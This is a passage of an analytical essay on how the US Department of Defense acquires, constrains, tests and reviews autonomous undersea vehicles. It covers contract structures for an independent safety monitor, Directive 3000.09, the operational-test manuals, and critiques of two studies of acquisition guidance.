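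DoD can buy prototypes through "other transactions", agreements outside most of the ordinary procurement rules. The parties negotiate terms that a normal contract would include by default. This flexibility attracts companies that would not otherwise work for DoD and suits a vehicle whose capabilities nobody yet knows. But if neither side raises the cable rule, data delivery or access for testers, the agreement may omit them.

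If the original competition and the agreement met certain conditions, DoD may move from a successful prototype to production without a new competition. By then, the company has a finished design and the government has lost most of its bargaining power. A short agreement can still protect the cable if it makes compliance part of the definition of success. For example, the prototype might have to complete 10 surveys beside a simulated cable, with an independent track and no violations. Ten surveys without a violation are weak statistical evidence, but the condition would force the company to design for the constraint from the start.

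### A separate contract line for the monitor

Fasano and Silva describe two ways to buy the monitor separately, under its own contract line or from a different contractor. These differ more than their thesis implies. A separate line with the same company gives the monitor its own price, delivery date and acceptance test. The government can then withhold payment for a poor monitor, and the company cannot quietly spend the monitor's budget on the planner. But the same managers still profit if the vehicle surveys more seabed.

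The company could profit substantially from surveying closer to the cable. Suppose it earns $5,000 for each square kilometre surveyed, and the cable runs for 10 km through the survey area. Going 100 m closer on both sides adds 2 km² and earns another $10,000 per survey, or $500,000 over 50 surveys. The company's engineers might do this without breaking the specification, by choosing the more optimistic of two plausible figures for the turning distance.

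Using a second company removes that temptation but makes integration harder. Two teams in one company might discover a mistake like the 30-second delay in casual conversation, while separate contractors might find it only during the first joint test. Schedules also become linked. If the government has to supply the planner to the monitor's developer and the planner is three months late, the developer can usually claim the cost of waiting.

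Liability also becomes less clear. If the heavier sonar widens the turn and the vehicle enters the zone, the planner's developer can point out that its software was never supposed to protect the cable. The monitor's developer used the turning distance the government gave it, and the sonar supplier met its weight limit. Each company may have fulfilled its contract, in which case the government pays for the repair. If a single contractor were responsible for the whole vehicle, the government would at least know whom to hold to SC-1.

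The program can reduce these problems by making one party responsible for integration. However, if the planner's developer integrates the vehicle, it regains influence over the monitor through schedules and access. If the government does it, the program office needs engineers who understand both products.

The thesis offers no evidence on how such a contract works in practice. A second contractor seems worthwhile only where the government already has the staff to own the interface and run joint tests. Otherwise, a separate line with the same contractor and certification by somebody outside the program would keep much of the benefit at lower risk. Fasano and Silva leave the program manager responsible for certifying that the monitor's constraints satisfy safety and legal policy, which is a weak point because the program manager also answers for the schedule.

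DoD's rules on critical safety items, which are parts whose failure could kill someone, destroy a system or cause significant damage, are a precedent for outside approval. According to the Defense Acquisition University page, programs may buy aviation and ship parts in this class only from sources that the responsible systems command has approved. The rule covers parts, assemblies and support equipment, so a software-only monitor would fit awkwardly, but the Navy could apply the same principle to it.

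### Limits set by the supplier

The constraints so far have all come from the government, but a supplier can also restrict how the buyer uses its product. According to the Defense Acquisition University page, commercial licences can be very restrictive and may limit the vendor's liability. For example, the company that supplies the survey vehicle's sonar classifier might forbid its use for selecting targets. This limit on what the system may do would come from a licence rather than a hazard.

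The program should record such a limit in the requirements baseline like any other, with the licence as its source. Otherwise a later team might add a weapon to the vehicle without knowing that the classifier's licence prohibits it. The limit may also conflict with an order, because a commander could have lawful authority to attack a contact that the vehicle identified with the restricted software, even though the licence forbids it. Both sides have reasonable concerns. The supplier knows the classifier's weaknesses and may not want to answer for deaths it helped to cause, while the government will not want a company to decide which lawful missions it can carry out.

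How a licence limit is enforced matters as much as how it is worded. If the supplier can only sue for breach of contract, the limit does not change how the vehicle behaves at sea. If the software has to check its licence and shuts down when the check fails, a submerged vehicle could lose its classifier during a mission, which would be a new hazard for the safety team to analyse. Before signing, the parties should agree who interprets the limit, whether the supplier may change it during the contract, and what happens to vehicles already at sea if the parties have a dispute.

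## Where DoD policy supplies a method and where it does not

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on. A supplier limit that shut down a sonar classifier at sea after a failed licence check would plainly go against that policy. No such clear policy covers the survey vehicle's own limits, and a program office has to read several documents to work out what it must do about them.

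Fasano and Silva's claim that DoD lacks structured methods for behaviour constraints could be true in two ways. DoD might have published no adequate technique for some part of the work, or it might have published techniques for all of it without requiring anybody to connect them. Research and better guidance can supply a missing technique, but getting people to connect existing ones takes a rule, or at least a program manager who insists on it. Whether a document is binding therefore matters as much as its content. DoD directives, instructions and manuals bind the department's staff, while guidebooks and toolkits only advise them.

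### What Directive 3000.09 covers

DoD's firmest rules on autonomous behaviour are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers both types but excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous.

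The directive therefore does not cover the survey vehicle or any other unarmed vehicle in Fasano and Silva's representative undersea program. Fitting a torpedo would bring the survey vehicle under the directive but would do little to protect the cable. The directive requires designers to minimise failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements, in which a weapon attacks people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. A vehicle that drifts into the 500 m zone has not engaged anything. The cable's main protection would be the directive's requirement to follow MIL-STD-882E, which DoD's engineering policy already applies to the unarmed vehicle.

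The glossary adds that minimising failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A system therefore cannot meet the requirement by going unused, like a vehicle left at the pier to protect the cable.

### Limits on time and area

For weapons, the directive contains something close to a behaviour constraint. A system must complete its engagements within the timeframe and geographic area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

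This rule has a trigger and a response but no numbers. Suppose an armed version of the survey vehicle may engage targets only inside a box 20 km by 10 km, for six hours. After the vehicle has travelled 40 km since its last position fix, its estimated position could be wrong by 200 m, so the software should move the boundary inward by 200 m on every side. That reduces the usable area from 200 km² to about 188 km².

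The word "complete" has a larger effect, because a torpedo that runs at 25 m/s for up to four minutes can travel 6 km after launch. The vehicle therefore must not fire during the last four minutes of its window, or at a target that could lead the torpedo out of the box. A program that checked only the vehicle's position at launch could break the limit with any shot near the edge. Operator input is rarely available under water, and if nobody can recall the torpedo, all these checks have to happen before launch.

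The directive leaves the program to work this out. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For the AI elements, the same official works with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer on testable requirements for DoD's AI ethical principles. Neither task clearly includes a list of things a learned planner must not do. However, a hand-written monitor is a non-AI element, so a program that puts its limits in a separate monitor brings them under the clearer of the two duties. This gives programs a policy reason to use the sidecar, in addition to the technical one.

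### Senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

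The directive gives reviewers seven matters to verify before development and seven before fielding. Before development, they must verify that the design keeps engagements within the intended time and area. The fielding list covers reliability, training, legal review and other matters, but does not repeat that limit. The directive's general policy still requires testing to give confidence that the limit holds, but reviewers who worked only from the fielding list would not have to check whether the vehicle stays within the limit it was designed to meet.

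Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from the senior review, as are certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. The wording of a constraint can therefore determine how much review a weapon gets. The armed vehicle is semi-autonomous and exempt if its software has no mode in which it selects its own targets and it may fire only at a target that a commander has individually selected and approved. If the program removes that constraint, the same vehicle will probably need all the approvals.

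The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required DoD to report each waiver to the defense committees within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

The directive sets out a structured procedure, but the public record gives little evidence of how strictly officials apply the lists or how well the procedure works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the process for any particular weapon.

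### Regression testing under the directive

The directive also covers software updates. Any change after initial operational testing must be verified and tested enough to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers should use automated tools where feasible and look for new operating states. If the change alters how the system moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

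Operating states are a natural way to describe software with named modes, such as transit, search and engage. But a retrained planner can keep the same modes and transitions while choosing very different routes, and a tester who compared only the modes would miss the change. The rule that every change needs appropriate testing still applies, but the glossary does not define "critical safety features". If nobody has designated R-1, the minimum estimated distance from the cable, as such a feature, testers have no specific duty to check it again.

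A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the reviewers approved, so that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive gives no measure of "substantially". The reviewers could set one in the approval, much as an official can agree in advance on conditions for accepting a new version's risk.

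Before fielding, the reviewers must also confirm that somebody is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way forces use the weapon. An armed vehicle would therefore need a plan for noticing that its navigation error was growing, but the directive doesn't require such a plan for the unarmed vehicle.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The directive may soon change. The White House memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). On 16 September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still described the 2023 text as DoD's requirement. The January 2023 version therefore appears to be the one to judge, although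 DoD may have since replaced it or issued changes without making them public.

The directive's central requirement is politically contested. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) states that a January DoD memo on AI "apparently removed" this requirement. The group campaigns against fully autonomous weapons, and its wording is tentative. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update.

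Congress may put some of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would make the existing review a legal requirement and add criteria for verification and testing. Weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms, ways for people to intervene, and records of how they selected targets. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass Congress.

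The Senate draft includes a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would let one program learn from another's monitor interventions. It would also require human supervision and manual control. This would be much harder to provide on a submerged vehicle that is out of contact, so a program would need to know whether an automatic fallback would meet the requirement.

Even the current directive cites the manual of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System as a source of rules on survivability, although DoD replaced that system in January 2026, according to DAU. The reference needs updating because a program tracing a requirement through it would reach a process that no longer exists.

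### The operational-test manual

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out responsibilities and procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its stated purpose is not limited to weapons, so it fits the survey vehicle better than the directive does. It implements *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which covers operational testing of systems bought through the DoD acquisition system. DoD Manual 5000.100 gives procedures for contributing operational-test plans to a program's test strategy or master plan.

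These documents are substantial evidence against the thesis's claim as it applies to testing. DoD has a binding manual specifically for operational tests of autonomous systems, which predates the thesis by 18 months. But the manual is for testing, and a test team cannot check a limit that nobody has written down. If the program office never recorded the distance from the cable as a requirement, testers might notice a vehicle passing 300 m away but would have no agreed reason to call it a failure.

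Funding for this work is also uncertain. According to Liang, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the operational test office's budget by two-thirds. Under Directive 3000.09, that office oversees standards for testing weapons after a change and directs some of the extra tests. Such a cut could leave the office with too few people to carry out these duties.

### The toolkit and the guidebooks

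The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's Responsible AI Toolkit, published in 2023, gives project teams a voluntary process for identifying and tracking risks and checking their work against DoD's AI ethical principles. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with those principles, and teams can use the toolkit to help meet that requirement.

The principles do not supply a method for behaviour constraints. "Governable" comes close, calling for systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate if they behave in unintended ways. "Traceable" calls for staff to understand the technology and to have methods, data sources and documentation that they can audit. A team could satisfy it with good records of the training data and still have no trace link from the cable hazard to a test.

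The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems covers far more of the engineering, including STPA, runtime assurance and fault injection, but a program office is not required to follow it. OUSW(R&E), the research and engineering office responsible for the guidebook, says its purpose is supporting tests and "informing" program managers and engineers. The department's companion *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is also meant to support developmental testing.

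The documents are also poorly connected. The autonomy guidebook's section on DoD policies lists five documents, including Directive 3000.09, but not Manual 5000.101, which had been in force for nine months when the guidebook was published. The omission may be because developmental and operational testing are separate disciplines, but a constraint has to undergo both. A developmental tester who follows the guidebook could plan 30,000 simulated missions without arranging to record the data that operational testers will need.

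### Lugo and Davis on the software pathway

Lugo and Davis tested whether the documents around the Software Acquisition Pathway give a program office enough guidance to buy AI. They invented two programs, one with AI and one with conventional software, and broke each into separate acquisition episodes. They then followed both through the pathway's planning phase. Wherever a program would have to produce a document or make a decision, they rated the support in the official guidance as explicit, partial or absent.

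The ratings cover eight ways buying AI differs from buying ordinary software. For example, training data affects how well the product works, models can get worse as conditions change, and testers cannot try every input. Because the conventional program follows the same path, comparing it with the AI program can show whether guidance is weak for AI in particular or for all software.

Lugo and Davis found consistent support for modular development and general cybersecurity. Support was weaker or absent for managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain, and dealing with performance drift. Supplementary documents filled some of these gaps but not all. Program offices therefore have to rely on their own interpretations, which may differ.

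Three of the four gaps affect the cable directly:

| Gap | Consequence for the survey vehicle |
|---|---|
| Model traceability | The program may be unable to show which data and settings produced version 3.3 of the route planner. |
| Retraining triggers | Nobody has set how large a navigation error, or how unfamiliar a seabed, calls for a new model and new tests. |
| Performance drift | The planner may trigger the monitor more often each month without anyone having a duty to respond. |

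This is better evidence than the thesis provides, because Lugo and Davis specify the documents and decisions they examined. But they followed invented programs on paper, so the ratings measure the guidance, not how real teams fill the gaps. They also assessed the planning phase, while the cable's hardest problems, such as retesting a new planner every month, come later, in the execution phase.

The list of 20 documents also leaves out Directive 3000.09, Manual 5000.101, MIL-STD-882E and both test guidebooks. For an armed vehicle, Directive 3000.09 would at least partly fill the gaps on retesting and drift. The gaps shown in the ratings therefore apply best to a program much like the survey vehicle's, with an unarmed system and staff who work mainly from the pathway's own documents.

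GAO's findings suggest that better documents alone would not be enough. Lugo and Davis cite a GAO finding that programs applied modern software practices inconsistently even after DoD updated its policies. The problem seems to have continued, since GAO's 2026 weapons assessment found that most of the programs it reviewed still did not fully follow leading companies' iterative practices. These findings concern software and product development in general, not behaviour constraints, but a new rule on constraints would go to the same program offices.

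### Duties and techniques at each step

The table shows what the DoD texts provide for each step. "Weapons" marks duties that come from Directive 3000.09 and do not apply to the unarmed survey vehicle.

| Step | Mandatory | Advisory | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive | The risk process in MIL-STD-882E. Weapons: a legal review | STPA | A duty to turn each serious hazard into a constraint |
| Write | Weapons: limits on the time and area of engagements | Guidance on requirements for autonomy | A standard place for prohibitions in the statement of need |
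| Trace | A hazard log, and digital models for most new programs | Assurance cases, and links from capabilities to tests | A duty to link each hazard to a constraint, a software version and a test |
| Enforce | Weapons: end the engagement or ask an operator if the limits cannot hold | Runtime assurance | A duty to enforce constraints independently of the planner |
| Test | Operational testing. Weapons: realistic tests against adaptive adversaries | Boundary search, fault injection and formal methods | In Directive 3000.09, a figure for the acceptable rate of unintended engagements |
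| Re-verify | A new risk acceptance if the risk rises. Weapons: appropriate tests after every change | Continuous testing and code isolation | Clear retraining triggers on the software pathway |

Every row has an entry in the advisory column, so a lack of techniques can't be the main problem. Most entries in the last column are missing duties or decisions, and several concern the connection between one step and the next.

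A program could meet the mandatory requirements for the survey vehicle and still lose track of the cable rule. Its safety team rates the hazard and records a mitigation. Its engineers build a digital model that traces the planner to the need for a seabed map. The operational testers run realistic missions, none of which goes near a cable, and an official accepts a Medium risk. Nobody is required to check that the mitigation in the hazard log is the behaviour the testers tried to provoke.

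DoD therefore does provide structured methods for deriving and testing constraints, contrary to Fasano and Silva's broad claim that it does not yet do so. Their narrower criticism is that DoD rarely treats these constraints as formal requirements and carries them through a system's life. This fits the texts well, especially for unarmed systems, to which none of the duties marked "Weapons" apply.

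The techniques have gaps, mostly where a learned model is involved. The available methods for choosing which tests to repeat after retraining can miss serious regressions, and there is no reliable method for policy to require. Directive 3000.09 acknowledges a similar problem by making the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability a matter for research priorities. The White House memorandum ordered the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. Agencies will publish these methods only "where appropriate", so some may remain unpublished.

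### What the thesis can support

Fasano and Silva describe their research as a qualitative managerial inquiry. They built a framework from professional literature, government reports, acquisition guidance and case analyses. They did not test an algorithm, measure performance or try the framework on a real program.

This approach is reasonable for proposing a framework, but it is weaker support for the thesis's factual claims, such as that programs "rarely" treat negative requirements as formal requirements. Researchers could measure how rarely by checking what share of the prohibitions in the hazard logs of 30 autonomous systems reappear in the systems' specifications as requirements with a test. Coen and Benn's review of Marine Corps cybersecurity documents came closer to this.

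Fasano and Silva are well placed to notice when programs omit something, so their experience deserves some weight. Fasano has more than 35 years of naval service, including work on undersea testing and the protection of seabed infrastructure. Silva has spent over 16 years on submarine programs and was a test director for the Virginia class. But the thesis does not present this experience as data, so a reader cannot tell how many programs a judgement is based on or whether others went better.

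The executive summary says applying the framework to the representative program "improves traceability" and helps identify risks early. An imagined program can show that the parts of a framework fit together, but not that the framework improves anything, because there is no record of what would have happened without it. A modest trial would be more informative. Two teams could receive the same vehicle description, with only one using the framework, and reviewers could compare how many seeded hazards each team carried through to a valid test.

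The focus on undersea vehicles also limits how widely the conclusions apply. An operator could make some decisions for an aircraft with a reliable data link, so the balance between fixed rules and human judgement might differ.

Fasano and Silva conclude that "incremental adaptation of existing acquisition processes is insufficient", but their own proposal looks fairly incremental. A program office could put negative requirements in its existing baseline, buy a sidecar through an existing contract, and recheck the constraints in its existing test program. The sidecar is a significant change to the vehicle's design, but none of these steps needs a new acquisition pathway.

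Lugo and Davis also recommend changes within the current system, including a sub-path for AI within the software pathway and specific improvements to its documents. The two works disagree more in tone than in substance. Both oppose an "incremental" approach that leaves each program to adapt the guidance for itself, but both propose something like adding a few compulsory entries to documents that programs already write, which could also be called incremental.

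### Whether more mandatory documents would slow fielding

Many DoD leaders want fewer obligations. The White House memorandum says that earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption", while competitors continued to field their own systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the officials setting up a new command for uncrewed forces gave 1 October 2027 as the date for its first operational capability. They issued that schedule on 30 November 2026, which leaves them ten months. The 50 days of sea trials planned for the survey vehicle would take about a sixth of that time.

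Delay does military harm, since a commander who lacks an uncrewed vehicle may have to send a crew into the same waters. Rules designed for one expensive vehicle could also be absurd for thousands of cheap drones that forces expect to lose. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) similarly recommends that DoD adapt its test-safety policies, because the failure of an uncrewed system poses a different risk to human life from the failure of a crewed one.

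Another objection is that compulsory documents may produce paperwork without changing any designs. GAO's finding that software policy changed faster than practice supports this. Lugo and Davis also cite work by Dunlap, who attributes slow reform to entrenched business practices, old certification processes and workforce constraints. Another mandatory form would not remove these obstacles and could take up more staff time.

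The burden depends on what DoD makes mandatory. Suppose each of the survey vehicle's 50 constraints has six trace links, and each link takes half an hour to record and half an hour to check. The work would take 300 hours, or between seven and eight weeks for one person. If DoD required tracing only for the 10 constraints that protect against the worst losses, it would take 60 hours. New approvals would probably be a greater burden. If three officials each took two weeks to sign, the program could wait six weeks and gain no new information about the vehicle.

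The objection is therefore much stronger against extra approvals than against extra records. DoD could require programs to link each of their most serious hazards to a constraint, a software version and a test, and let them use the tools they already have. It should base the threshold for this requirement on the possible loss rather than the vehicle's price, because a cut cable costs the same to repair whatever the vehicle cost.

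A rule like this could also save time later, because the links would show testers which results an update leaves valid.

### The British approach

The United Kingdom's standard for human control is similarly open-ended. According to The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, the UK operates under "appropriate human oversight", as set out in the Ministry of Defence's AI policy, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. Version 1.1 of that policy is dated 13 November 2024. The ministry's wider doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. These phrases would be no easier for an engineer to test than DoD's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

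British safety cases are more relevant to the missing connections. Defence Standard 00-56, which the ministry applies through its contracts, requires a contractor to give a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The autonomy guidebook only recommends the equivalent assurance case, so American programs can leave it out. A compulsory safety case for the cable would require someone to justify the links between hazard, constraint and evidence, but it would still focus on safety, so the risk of a diplomatic crisis might need separate treatment.

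A required safety case can also be badly wrong. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors. It concluded that many people had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that this assumption had undermined the work. If DoD required safety cases for autonomous systems, it would also need reviewers with enough time, expertise and independence to reject a bad one.
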